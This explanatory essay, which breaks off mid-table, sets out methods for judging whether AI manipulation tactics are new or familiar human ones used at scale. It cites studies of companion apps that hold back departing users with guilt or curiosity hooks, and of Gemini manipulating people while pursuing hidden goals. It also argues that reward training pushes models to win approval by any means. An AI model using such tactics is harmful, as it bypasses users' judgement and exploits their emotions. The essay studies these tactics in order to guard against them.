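# How to tell new AI manipulation tactics from familiar human ones that are recombined or carried out at superhuman speed and scale

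## What counts as a new manipulation tactic

An AI system manipulates a person when it changes what that person believes, wants or does at least partly by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Everyday language has names for many of the ways people manipulate one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* mentions examples such as the guilt trip, gaslighting, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. A chatbot that manipulates someone may use one of these tactics, combine several in a new way, or do something no person has ever done. It may also use a familiar tactic faster and more often than a person could.

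A user of a companion app, a chatbot marketed as a friend or partner, types that it's time for her to head out. The companion answers that this is okay, but it wants to say one more thing before she goes. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) open *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* with this exchange. They collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user, and found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. They then randomly assigned 1,161 people to different replies in a chat of their own design. People sent 3.6 further messages on average after the "one more thing" line, compared with 0.23 after a plain goodbye.

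The paper calls such replies "a novel class of relational influence tactics", which could mean three things, each needing different evidence. The first is that nobody had held a person back this way before. That is false, because the line opens an information gap, which psychologists had described by 1994, and talkative hosts keep guests at the door the same way. The second, more plausibly, is that the arrangement is new, since people don't usually say goodbye to software, and these apps use an old hook at the exact moment when a customer does. The third is that the scale could be new, since these apps have hundreds of millions of users and can use the hook on any of them at any hour.

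### The basic terms

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, honest or not. Some writers use the word only for honest argument. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use it for both rational persuasion (facts, sound reasons, trustworthy evidence) and manipulation. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

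Manipulation is influence that works at least partly by deceiving the target or bypassing their judgement. Deception, which means causing a false belief, is only one way to manipulate someone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes.

Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their account, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. But another of the companion lines, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", hides very little, and most people would still call it manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction between manipulation that works outside the target's awareness and manipulation that works against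 the target's better judgement by stirring up feelings they are aware of. "Bypassing judgement" has to cover both kinds, or it would exclude the guilt trip. Philosophers haven't settled the definition, and *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that even the most influential current account, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, fails. This matters less for judging novelty than it might seem, provided the same definition applies to the AI case and the human cases compared with it.

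*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that communication researchers usually define persuasion as intentional. There is no agreed way to establish whether an AI system intends anything, but an analyst can ask whether a guilt trip is an old tactic without knowing whether the chatbot intended it.

A tactic is a repeatable way of influencing someone, as distinct from the words used on one occasion. A mechanism is the feature of human thought, emotion or social life through which the tactic works. In the companion exchange, the tactic is to hint at something unsaid just as the user leaves, and the mechanism is curiosity. The wording can mislead about the mechanism. "I exist solely for you" looks like an appeal to guilt, yet when De Freitas and colleagues measured participants' feelings, guilt explained none of the extra engagement after any of the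 lines. Anger explained part of it: people stayed to object. (The chats lasted fifteen minutes, perhaps too short for anyone to feel guilty about leaving.)

Judging whether a tactic is new also requires a reference repertoire, meaning a stated body of human tactics to compare it with. No official one exists. *Tactics of manipulation* (Buss and colleagues, 1987) found six types: charm, silent treatment, coercion, reason, regression and debasement. Five years later, *Manipulation in close relationships* (1992) reported twelve, including the original six. The two studies used different instruments and data, and the six additional tactics were presumably not invented between them.

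Lists of AI manipulation tactics consist largely of familiar human ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) includes false promises, false urgency and appeals to guilt. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes seventeen tactics, including flattery and the foot in the door (getting a small commitment first). A rater who can only pick from such a list cannot label a tactic as new.

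### Two questions and six cells

The first question is whether the tactic is known, a recombination, or new in kind. A known tactic is already in the reference repertoire. A recombination arranges known tactics in a way that is not in the repertoire. A tactic that is new in kind uses a mechanism, or a way of reaching one, that the repertoire lacks. The second question is whether a person could have carried out the tactic with the same speed, volume, reach, persistence and tailoring. If not, the execution is superhuman.

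Any answer to the first question can be combined with either answer to the second, which gives six cells. The examples under "recombination" and "new in kind" are hypothetical.

| | Known tactic | Recombination | New in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Within human range** | A chatbot answers one user's goodbye with "You're leaving already?" | At ordinary typing speed, a chatbot gets a user to write down reasons for a purchase and later quotes them back as a stranger's advice, a sequence with no human record | A short message, which a person could have typed, shifts choices through a quirk of reading that no human persuader has ever used |
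| **Superhuman** | The same line goes to a million users in one evening | A system tries thousands of orderings of flattery, guilt and scarcity on live users and settles on a different unrecorded one for each | A system times every word to a reader's measured hesitations and triggers a response that no person has been able to trigger |

People often confuse "superhuman" with "new" because they judge novelty by their own experience. In *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) call this B-novelty, for "beholder", meaning that something can be new to the person looking at it without being new to its producer or to history. A user who has never had a friend awake at every hour may find an AI's constant guilt-tripping new, even though guilt-tripping is a familiar human tactic.

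Unusual success also doesn't show that a tactic is new. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people talk through everyday problems with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive to steer them, and measured how far their beliefs moved. They then scored the transcripts with four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Scores for deception, ethics and manipulative strategies had almost no correlation with the size of the shift (all within 0.05 of zero). Only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated with it, and weakly (0.137). This suggests that a large effect is a poor guide to which tactic produced it, but the evidence is indirect because none of the scores measured novelty and GPT-4o produced all of them.

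The research literature doesn't always separate new risks from new tactics. El-Sayed and colleagues write that generative AI creates a new risk profile because a system can adjust its approach to each reply, long conversations let it influence someone in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what it writes. All three can be true even if the system uses only tactics available to a patient human manipulator.

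The two questions overlap only in the bottom right cell, where a mechanism may be possible only at machine speed. One test is to imagine the tactic slowed down. If it still works, but less well, the difference is one of execution. If it no longer works because the effect depends on the pace itself, the tactic may be new in kind.

### What creativity research offers

Margaret Boden's work on creativity provides the closest thing to a ready-made vocabulary for kinds of novelty. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style or theory, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules that define the space. For example,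 the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop the assumption that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene was a ring. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) classifies the three by whether the change is in where the structure came from, in the particular solution, or in the rules for what counts as a solution.

Recombination corresponds to the combinational type of creativity, and "new in kind" corresponds roughly to the transformational type. The exploratory type shows that something can be superhuman without being new in kind. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies AlphaGo's move 37, which startled professional Go players, as exploratory. AlphaGo was better than its human opponent but played by the same rules.

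Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever or whatever produces them (P-creative, for psychological) from ideas that have never occurred before in history (H-creative). If a model discovered the guilt trip by trial and error, with no example of one in its training data, the tactic would be P-creative but not H-creative, because people have long used it. Only the historical sense counts in deciding whether a tactic is new.

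The analogy is loose, though. A new variant of the guilt trip is exploration in Boden's terms, but the grid has no column for exploration, so the variant goes under "known". Boden also admits that the boundary between exploration and transformation is not sharp, because even a trivial rule change makes something possible that wasn't before, and somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

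Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, objects that Boden never makes clear which rules define a conceptual space. He splits the rules into two sets. R determines what belongs in the space, and T is the strategy a particular creator uses to search it. A system with a better T can reach points that no one else has found, even if R stays the same. Wiggins adds that such a find may matter more than many transformations, so classifying a tactic as "known tactic, superhuman execution" does not mean it is harmless.

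More fundamentally, manipulation fits Boden's account of creativity poorly because a manipulator has no rules to drop. Nobody can give up a fact about how people respond to flattery the way Kekulé could give up an assumption about carbon. A tactic that is new in kind would exploit something already present in human psychology, so it would be closer to a discovery than to a change of style. Boden also counts only valuable ideas as creative, but a tactic can be new even if it fails on everyone.

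*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) raises a different objection, that Boden's categories assume a human creator, for whom transformation is rare and hard, and fit less well now that AI produces so much so quickly. That seems a good reason to ask about volume separately from novelty. The paper also warns against sliding from "sophisticated search" to "not really creative" to "safe to use". Someone who labels a tactic a recombination could make the same mistake and assume that it is safe.

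### Imitation and reward

Knowing how developers train language models doesn't settle which column to expect, because the stages of training pull in different directions.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict human text. That text includes manipulation, in novels for instance, and Carroll and colleagues point out that developers would struggle to filter it out because it can be so subtle. The model therefore learns the human repertoire of manipulation, or the written part of it. Franceschelli and Musolesi concluded from this that language models play an imitation game and can manage combinational or exploratory creativity at most. They were considering the models and training methods of the time.

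Later stages of training use reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the model towards answers that human raters prefer, and Carroll and colleagues think this likely creates an incentive to win approval by any available means. A recommender system rewarded for engagement might draw viewers into a long video series, so that they keep watching because of the time they have already invested. A tactic that works earns the reward whether or not any person has tried it before.

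Reward could in principle lead a model away from human practice, but the examples that Carroll and colleagues give are familiar tactics: appealing to sunk costs, using a confident tone to cover a wrong answer, and using emojis to play on the emotions. This is to be expected, because training can only reward what the model produces, and a model that starts from human text mostly produces human-like moves. Franceschelli and Musolesi add that tuning to human preferences tends to make output less varied. On this reasoning, reward is more likely to produce recombination and better execution, though tactics that are new in kind are possible after long optimisation against real people's reactions. This conclusion rests on an argument about training, not on measurement. Carroll and colleagues also raise the possibility that a system represents people in terms unlike human ones, in which case its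 plans to influence them might not be recognisable as such, and a new tactic of that sort would be easy to miss.

The companion apps show that a tactic's origin may reveal little about whether it is new. The farewell lines could come from clingy characters in fiction, from tuning for engagement, or from the personas that users and companies write. De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative farewells in Flourish and take this as a sign that a company's design aims matter, which is plausible but rests on one app. Even proof that the lines came from training on reward wouldn't make the tactic new, because trial and error can rediscover an old trick.

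Each case therefore needs testing, in a particular order. Analysts first describe the tactic at a stated level of abstraction, since "an emotional appeal" will always have a precedent and an exact sentence almost never will. They then ask experts to label it and search the human record for earlier uses. If they find no clear precedent, they estimate how unlikely the move would be for a human. Last, they examine execution through experiments that hold speed, volume and tailoring equal, because an experimenter has to know what the tactic is before giving a slower version of it to a person.

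## Describing a tactic so that it can be compared

Whether a tactic has a precedent depends on how the analyst describes it. A description as broad as "it exploits trust" fits every confidence trick, while a word-for-word transcript matches almost no other case. Someone can therefore make an AI system's tactic look old by describing it broadly, or unprecedented by describing it in detail, without saying anything false.

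### Four levels of description

Whether a tactic looks new depends on how specifically it is described, as the farewell line from the companion apps shows. At the level of wording, the companion tells a user that leaving is okay but that it wants to say one more thing. Changing a few words produces a different message, so novelty at this level is easy to achieve. The next level lists the steps in order: the user says goodbye, the companion accepts it, then hints at something unsaid and stops. Talkative hosts do the same when guests are at the front door. The mechanism, curiosity about missing information, is just as familiar. The general aim is to keep somebody from leaving, which people have tried to do for too long to date the first attempt.

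The farewell line is new only at the level of wording. A recombination has a new sequence of steps, while a tactic that is new in kind uses a new mechanism or reaches a mechanism in a new way.

Researchers who study dark patterns (interface designs that impair a user's ability to make free and informed choices) already describe them at several levels. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) uses three: a high-level strategy, a middle-level angle of attack and a low-level means of execution. *Dark Haptics* (2025) applies this scheme to phone vibrations. It suggests a pattern in which a phone vibrates unpleasantly when someone selects certain answers in an online form, and presents this as an addition at the lowest level. The pattern is a case of "emotional or sensory manipulation" at the middle level and of "interface interference" at the highest, and both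 categories were already in the catalogue. Whether the vibration counts as new therefore depends on the level at which it is described.

### A record for each tactic

A fair comparison needs the same information about both tactics. If the analyst describes the AI's behaviour turn by turn and the human precedent in a phrase, the AI's version will look new just because its description is more detailed. Recording both tactics in the same fixed fields prevents this.

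| Field | What to write down | Entry for the farewell hook |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | What the target wants, feels and knows beforehand | Has decided to leave and has said so |
| Mechanism | The feature of the person that does the work, and the evidence for it | Curiosity; anger may also play a part |
| Steps | What each side does, in order | Goodbye, acceptance, hint at something unsaid, pause |
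| Channel | Text, voice, screen layout, touch | Text chat inside the app |
| Resources | Time, staff, data about the target, number of attempts | One message within seconds; no personal data |
| Works if disclosed? | Whether the tactic survives the target's being told about it | Untested; the user still wouldn't know what the companion had to say |

The record should include the person's starting state because the same message can be a different tactic for a different person. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of the message among the things that affect how easily people are persuaded. For example, a hint that means little to someone in the middle of a conversation can keep someone who was about to close the app from leaving.

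The mechanism is usually a hypothesis, and the analyst should mark it as one until somebody has tested it. Speed and volume go in a separate field for resources so that they don't make a familiar sequence look unfamiliar. If the effect depends on speed itself, the analyst also records speed under mechanism.

The last field needs an experiment too. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some participants saw labels on the manipulative replies that gave the name of the tactic, how it might influence them and the hidden incentive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of participants without the labels. This suggests many such tactics depend on the target not noticing them. But the labels revealed the motive as well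 as the method, and the figure is an average over many tactics, so it can't fill in the field for any one tactic.

Noticing a tactic doesn't always protect people either. *Level Up or Game Over* (2024) describes a study of social media users who could generally tell interfaces with dark patterns from those without them, but not well enough to avoid the harm. A tactic that still works after people are told about it also requires a different defense from one that doesn't, even if the words are the same.

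### Novelty relative to a level and a repertoire

A verdict of novelty holds only relative to a named level of description and a named reference repertoire. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, offer a definition that can express this rule, though they wrote it for AI agents that meet unfamiliar situations and not for manipulation. In their framework a situation is new if even the most similar item in past experience differs from it by more than a set threshold. Adapted to tactics, the definition becomes:

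$$\text{new}(t \mid L, R) \iff \min_{r \in R} d_L(t, r) > \delta$$

Here *t* is the tactic and *R* is the reference repertoire. The term *d<sub>L</sub>(t, r)* is the difference between *t* and a known tactic *r* when the analyst describes both at level *L*, and *δ* is the largest difference that still counts as "the same tactic". In the simplest version, *d* is 0 if the two descriptions match and 1 if they don't, and *δ* is 0. The formula then tests only whether the description appears in the repertoire. For the farewell hook, with talkative hosts in *R*, the minimum is 0 at the level of steps and 1 at the level of wording.

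Adding entries to *R* can lower the minimum but never raise it. As long as the level and threshold stay fixed, further searching can therefore change a verdict from "new" to "old" but not the reverse. Every verdict of "new" is provisional, but one good precedent is enough to establish that a tactic is old.

If the description at each level follows from the one below, two tactics that match at one level must also match at every higher level. The verdict can then change only once as the analyst moves up, from new to familiar, and the analyst can report the highest level at which the tactic is still new. But the mechanism doesn't follow from the wording. "I exist solely for you" reads as a guilt trip but didn't work through guilt. A tactic with an exact verbal precedent could in principle work through a mechanism that no human has used, so the analyst always needs to check the mechanism separately.

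The record of past tactics also needs dates. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) lists three requirements for any judgement of novelty: a space of possible states, a measure of how much they differ and a record of experience. It adds that an unordered dataset can't show which of its samples came first. People now borrow phrases and methods from chatbots, so an undated sales script that matches an AI's tactic might be its source or a copy of it. A record of human tactics therefore needs a cut-off, such as the end of 2022, when chatbots based on language models came into wide use, or at least a date for each entry.

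### What the available repertoires leave out

Perhaps the best-known list is the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof (doing what others do), liking, authority and scarcity. He later added a seventh, unity. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) mentions the claim that the six cover all human persuasion. An analyst who accepts that claim must place every tactic under one of the principles, and so can never find one that is new in kind.

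The evidence for the principles is uneven. Bond's 2005 meta-analysis of 125 conformity experiments found a large average effect (0.89 standard deviations), and Franzen and Mader replicated the classic result in 2023. A 2022 meta-analysis by Barton and colleagues found that scarcity has a modest effect on what people intend to buy. Burger and colleagues found in 1997 that the effect of reciprocity had weakened considerably after a week. Few studies have directly tested whether liking causes compliance, and there are too few studies of any kind on unity to judge its effect.

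A principle stays in the repertoire even if the evidence for it is weak, because a tactic that people tried without success is still a precedent. Weak evidence does affect the mechanism field, though. If a chatbot did someone a favour and still influenced them months later, "reciprocity" would be a doubtful explanation, and the analyst would have to look for another.

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng et al., 2024) gives a more detailed list of 40 persuasion techniques, sorted into 13 strategies and drawn from psychology, communication, sociology, marketing and computational language research. The list covers both honest and dishonest techniques. A few take more than one step, such as the foot in the door and its reverse, the door in the face, where the persuader opens with a large request so that a smaller one seems reasonable. But most entries name a single move.

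*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), which uses the list to audit chatbots, opens with an example that shows what is lost when moves are labelled singly. A student tells a language model that depression is making it hard to finish assignments. The model replies that it's sorry, that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%. It then suggests asking what support the school offers. This is open persuasion, and arguably good advice, rather than manipulation. The paper labels the first figure social proof and the second evidence-based persuasion. Those labels omit the order in which the sympathy, the numbers and the suggestion came. A recombination consists of that kind of ordering, so it would be lost from the data.

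The list is also coarse about manipulation. A single entry, "exploiting weakness", covers any use of a person's vulnerabilities or insecurities. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, needed finer labels when they trained language models to argue historical criminal cases before another model that played the juror. They split the entry into belief coercion, authority impersonation and procedural manipulation, which gave them 42 strategies, and they don't claim that these are exhaustive. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) started with 45 candidates from Cialdini and other sources, and merged them into 41 because a pilot showed that several were hard to tell apart. A tactic can therefore be missing from one list and present in another because the lists divide tactics differently.

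A list of tactics also reflects the material it was made for. SemEval-2023, a competition for software that detects persuasion in news articles, used 23 techniques. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) lists them, from name-calling and whataboutism to slogans and repetition. The list suits propaganda but omits flattery and guilt-tripping. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares the 23 techniques with its own 48 strategies and finds full or partial counterparts for 20 of them. Many of the 48 have no counterpart among the 23, including fabrication, cherry-picking and misleading statistics.

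El-Sayed and colleagues map AI persuasion itself. They name six mechanisms (trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies and changes to the choice environment) and connect them with features of AI models, such as flattery or remembering what a user said earlier. The map covers things that lists of human tactics omit. Anthropomorphism, for example, is on no such list because a human persuader doesn't need to seem human. A match on this map therefore doesn't prove that a person ever used the tactic.

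Two further features make the map awkward as a test of novelty. It uses "mechanism" for psychological processes, abilities of the model and tactics such as gaslighting, so a match can be at any of these levels. The authors also kept only mechanisms with clear links to persuasion in existing research, which excludes anything unknown from the start. Changing how a tactic is described can also give an AI's version of it a human precedent. For example, the authors observe that an AI can't belong to anyone's peer group, so they rename peer pressure "social conformity pressure", which an AI can apply by saying that most people would disapprove.

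In *Understanding Scam Victims*, Stajano and Wilson (2011) report that almost all of the hundreds of frauds they documented rely on seven principles: distraction, social compliance, herd behaviour, dishonesty, deception, need and greed, and time pressure. Wilson had recreated many of the cons in front of hidden cameras for a BBC series, so the list is based on tricks that worked on members of the public. The list gives little information about the order in which a con uses them. The linguist David Maurer covers order better in *The Big Con* (1940), which describes the long con as a series of stages, from finding the victim to getting rid of him afterwards. Both works are about taking money from people, so they are less useful for describing a companion app that tries to gain a user's time and affection.

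Catalogues of deceptive interfaces are the most systematic of these repertoires. Gray and colleagues reduced 262 patterns from regulators, academics and a practitioner's website to 65 types. They found that European data protection authorities had renamed many patterns that researchers already knew, though a few, such as the "privacy maze", were new. When two of the sources published updates, the 17 extra patterns produced no new types. But *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024), which draws on 113 publications, has 24 types missing from Gray and colleagues' list. The updates had added no types because they came from sources already in the sample. These catalogues also concentrate on screens, menus and checkout pages, and include little about conversation.

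The farewell hook is a useful test of all these lists because it has a known human precedent.

| Repertoire | Closest entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cialdini's principles | Scarcity, if withheld information counts as scarce | New, unless the analyst stretches the entry |
| The 40 techniques of Zeng and colleagues | None that involves curiosity | New |
| SemEval's 23 techniques | None | New |
| The map by El-Sayed and colleagues | Relational statements, which fit "please don't leave" better than the hook | New |
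| The principles of Stajano and Wilson | Distraction, which holds the victim's interest while the hustler does something else | Partial match |
| The catalogue by Gray and colleagues | Emotional or sensory manipulation | Known, if curiosity counts as an emotion |

Four of the six would wrongly support a claim of novelty. A tactic's absence from one list is weak evidence that it is new, and an analyst who relies on lists needs to check several from different fields before searching for the particular mechanism.

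### Whose repertoire counts

In the historical sense, a tactic is new if no human has ever used it. No one can check this, since many manipulators leave no record. Boult and colleagues make the same point about their own framework, where only an all-knowing observer can establish that something is new to the world. In practice, a tactic has to be compared with those that experts have documented, whether the experts are psychologists, fraud investigators or con artists who wrote memoirs. If none matches, the accurate verdict is "no documented precedent", which is a weaker claim than "no precedent".

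A third standard is whether the target could recognise the tactic. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) defends a version of this standard for AI agents, treating novelty as a mismatch between what an agent expects and what it observes. For manipulation, the standard measures the target's vulnerability, which varies from person to person and changes as people learn. One participant in a pilot by Smith and colleagues felt that the chatbot was pushing but couldn't tell how until the interface named the tactic, even though the tactic itself hadn't changed.

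Comparing the standards reveals two kinds of error. Boult and colleagues use "faux novelty" for something old that appears new to the observer, and "imperceptible novelty" for something new that appears the same as past experience. An imperceptibly novel AI tactic might read like ordinary kindness, and users would have no reason to complain about it. Analysts who find cases through complaints would collect plenty of faux novelty and miss the imperceptible kind.

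### Is the choice of level arbitrary?

People ask whether a tactic is new in order to decide something, and that decision determines the level at which the analyst should describe the tactic. The verdict is therefore meaningful even though it depends on the level the analyst chooses. Gray and colleagues assign their levels to different users in this way, with low-level patterns for detection and higher levels for policy and law.

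An engineer writing a filter for particular phrases has to treat every rewording of the farewell hook as new. A regulator deciding whether an existing rule covers the hook needs to know its steps, which rewording doesn't change. Someone who teaches people to resist manipulation needs to know the mechanism, because if the hook works through curiosity, existing advice about clickbait may also apply. These three people give different answers about whether the hook is new, but the answers don't contradict one another because each describes the hook at a different level of detail.

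This reply still leaves some discretion in choosing the decision, and a company that wants its product to look harmless can choose a convenient one. Naming the decision and the level before looking for precedents makes that harder, as does reporting the verdict one level up and one level down. Boult and colleagues also warn against deciding too firmly in advance what matters to a task, because something new can affect it in an unforeseen way. For example, an analyst who had decided that only the text of a message mattered would miss that the farewell hook works on someone who is leaving.

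Setting the threshold *δ* takes judgement even when the level is fixed. A host who stops a guest at the door and an app that stops a customer from closing it follow the same steps, but the guest can see the host's face and may owe him some politeness. Two careful people can disagree about whether these differences are enough to make them different tactics, so one person's verdict shouldn't settle it.

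## Asking experts to label the tactics

Several experts working independently are less likely than one analyst to mistake an unfamiliar tactic for a new one. They read transcripts in which people and AI systems try to influence someone, and they name the tactics they recognise. Any tactic they can't name may be new, so other experts then look for earlier cases of a person using it.

### The procedure

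Analysts start by mixing human and AI transcripts and hiding which is which, because an expert who knows that a chatbot wrote a message may look harder for something strange in it. The transcripts should also come from the same kind of task. Otherwise, experts could mistake the difference between a sales call and a chat about insomnia for a difference between people and machines. One suitable task is the board game Diplomacy, whose players negotiate alliances and often betray them. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) studies the game using a single list of eight tactics.

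Even with names removed, experts may recognise a chatbot by its style, since chatbots tend to write long, polite replies with bullet points. Analysts can strip out the formatting and choose transcripts of similar length, but they shouldn't reword anything, since a small change of wording can remove a tactic. After the labelling, they can ask each expert to guess who wrote each transcript. If the guesses are much better than chance, the experts weren't really blind to the source, and the analysts should report this with the results.

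The next step is to recruit several kinds of expert. A fraud investigator knows the order in which a con unfolds, a negotiator knows how people apply pressure over a series of offers, and a psychologist knows which mechanisms have experimental support. Each expert works alone and labels every passage using a fixed list of tactics that includes an "unlisted" option. When they choose "unlisted", they describe in their own words what the persuader did, in what order, and why it might work.

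Offering an "unlisted" option doesn't mean that people will use it. A repost of Pew Research Center's guide to survey design, *Pew Question And Survey Design Article 1 New York School Resources* (2025), describes a poll that asked voters which issue mattered most to them. Of those who heard five possible answers, 8% gave an answer outside those five, compared with 43% of those who answered in their own words. Experts may be less suggestible than voters, but it would be safer for them to describe each tactic in their own words before they see the list.

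*Change My View?* (2026), a study of open persuasion in online debates, first had a language model describe the strategies in each reply in its own words, which produced more than 1,700 phrases. The researchers then reduced these to ten categories and had the model label every reply again. Along the way, they merged or removed categories with fewer than ten examples. Doing so makes sense for predicting which replies change people's minds, but anyone looking for new tactics should keep the small categories.

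Experts could also add unlisted tactics to a shared list as they work, as long as somebody relabels the earlier transcripts with the longer list. Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys* describes a survey in which the New York City Mayor's Office offered residents 25 ideas for a greener city and let them add their own. Residents contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas.

Finally, a second panel receives the free descriptions and searches for precedents. Its members haven't labelled anything, so they have no earlier verdict to defend. Unlike the first panel, they should assume that somebody has used the tactic before and try to find out who.

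Research on AI-written science proposals suggests that this change of instruction can reverse a verdict. In an earlier study, experts rated a shuffled set of proposals by people and by a language model, and found the model's more novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to presume plagiarism and look for the sources. The experts found that 24% of 50 AI-written research documents had copied or borrowed heavily from existing work, and the source papers' authors confirmed the matches. The flagged documents included two of the four proposals that the earlier study had published as examples.

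Gupta and Pruthi didn't run the same search on human-written proposals, which might also have contained plenty of borrowing. A second panel on manipulation should therefore look for precedents for the unlisted human tactics as well as the AI ones. It could also adapt Gupta and Pruthi's five-point scale. They gave a 5 to a document that matched one or two earlier papers step for step, a 4 to one that combined parts of two or three, and a 1 to one that was completely original. Only two of the 50 documents received a 1. For tactics, a 5 would mean "known" and a 4 would usually mean "recombination".

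### An audit that used a fixed list

*Spontaneous Persuasion*, the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, is a large example of labelling by list. It covers open persuasion in everyday advice, and the most common technique it found was the logical appeal, so it is only indirect evidence about manipulation.

The researchers took 40 popular posts from Reddit forums on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations, and turned each into a one-sentence question. Language models then played both the user and the assistant in 6,000 conversations. The simulated users had 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts, and five models played the assistant. The researchers told the assistant to be persuasive in some conversations and just to reply in the others. For comparison, they collected the most upvoted human comments on the same posts.

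| | Model turns | Human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number labelled | 7,657 | 372 |
| Share with at least one technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Techniques found, out of 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Techniques found only in this group | 9 | 1 (threats) |
| Share with a logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |

People appealed to negative emotions more often than the models did, and relied more on the testimony of non-experts. The models adapted to the topic, using encouragement in 53.1% of their turns about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. Qwen3 came closest to the human mix of techniques, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. Instructing the models to persuade raised their use of framing by 18.4 percentage points and reduced invitations to reflect to 3.7% of turns.

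The models used 26 of the 27 techniques that appeared in the human comments. The annotator could only name techniques from a list of human ones, so a new tactic would have received the nearest familiar name or no label at all. The annotator could also name at most three techniques per turn, so an unusual technique in a long reply could have been left out in favor of more prominent ones. The audit is therefore evidence that models make heavy use of familiar techniques, but it doesn't rule out that they also use new ones.

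Comparing 35 techniques with 27 is also misleading because there were about 20 times as many model turns as human comments. If people and models both used a technique once in every 1,000 messages, the chance of finding at least one example would be over 99.9% in 7,657 model turns but only about 31% in 372 human comments. A few techniques like this would make the models' repertoire look wider even if the two were identical. A fairer comparison would use the average number of techniques found in many random samples of 372 model turns.

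The absence of threats from the model turns is more informative because it comes from the larger sample. At a rate of one threat in every 372 turns, the models should have made about 20. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that models either lack the social leverage such techniques need or have learned in training to avoid them.

### Counting eight manipulative cues

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* studies manipulation directly, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with one of two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, both of which had a hidden goal, or read a set of cards. One version had instructions to pursue its goal with manipulative tactics, and the other had instructions not to deceive anyone.

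After consulting specialists in psychology, sociology, political science and economics, the researchers chose eight cues to count. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. A language model then looked for the cues in the public policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the version given only a hidden goal.

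The 8.8% suggests that a model may manipulate people without being told to. It doesn't measure novelty, because the researchers counted only these eight familiar tactics. The companion apps' tactic of hinting at something unsaid would probably have scored zero.

The frequency of the cues was also a poor predictor of success. In the public policy experiments, the version instructed to manipulate used them more than three times as often as the other version, but the two didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their minds, signed a petition or donated money. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

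These are correlations, and a model might use guilt because the person is already resisting. But they are a good reason to label failed attempts as well as successful ones. An analyst who gives the experts only conversations where the manipulation worked could miss a new tactic that failed.

### Agreement about rare labels

Two experts can agree about nearly every item and still disagree about which tactics are unlisted. The usual way to detect this is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

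$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the proportion of items on which the experts agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that two experts each flag 20 of 1,000 items as unlisted, and that they agree on 8 of them.

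| | Expert B flags it | Expert B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A flags it | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Expert A doesn't | 12 | 968 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

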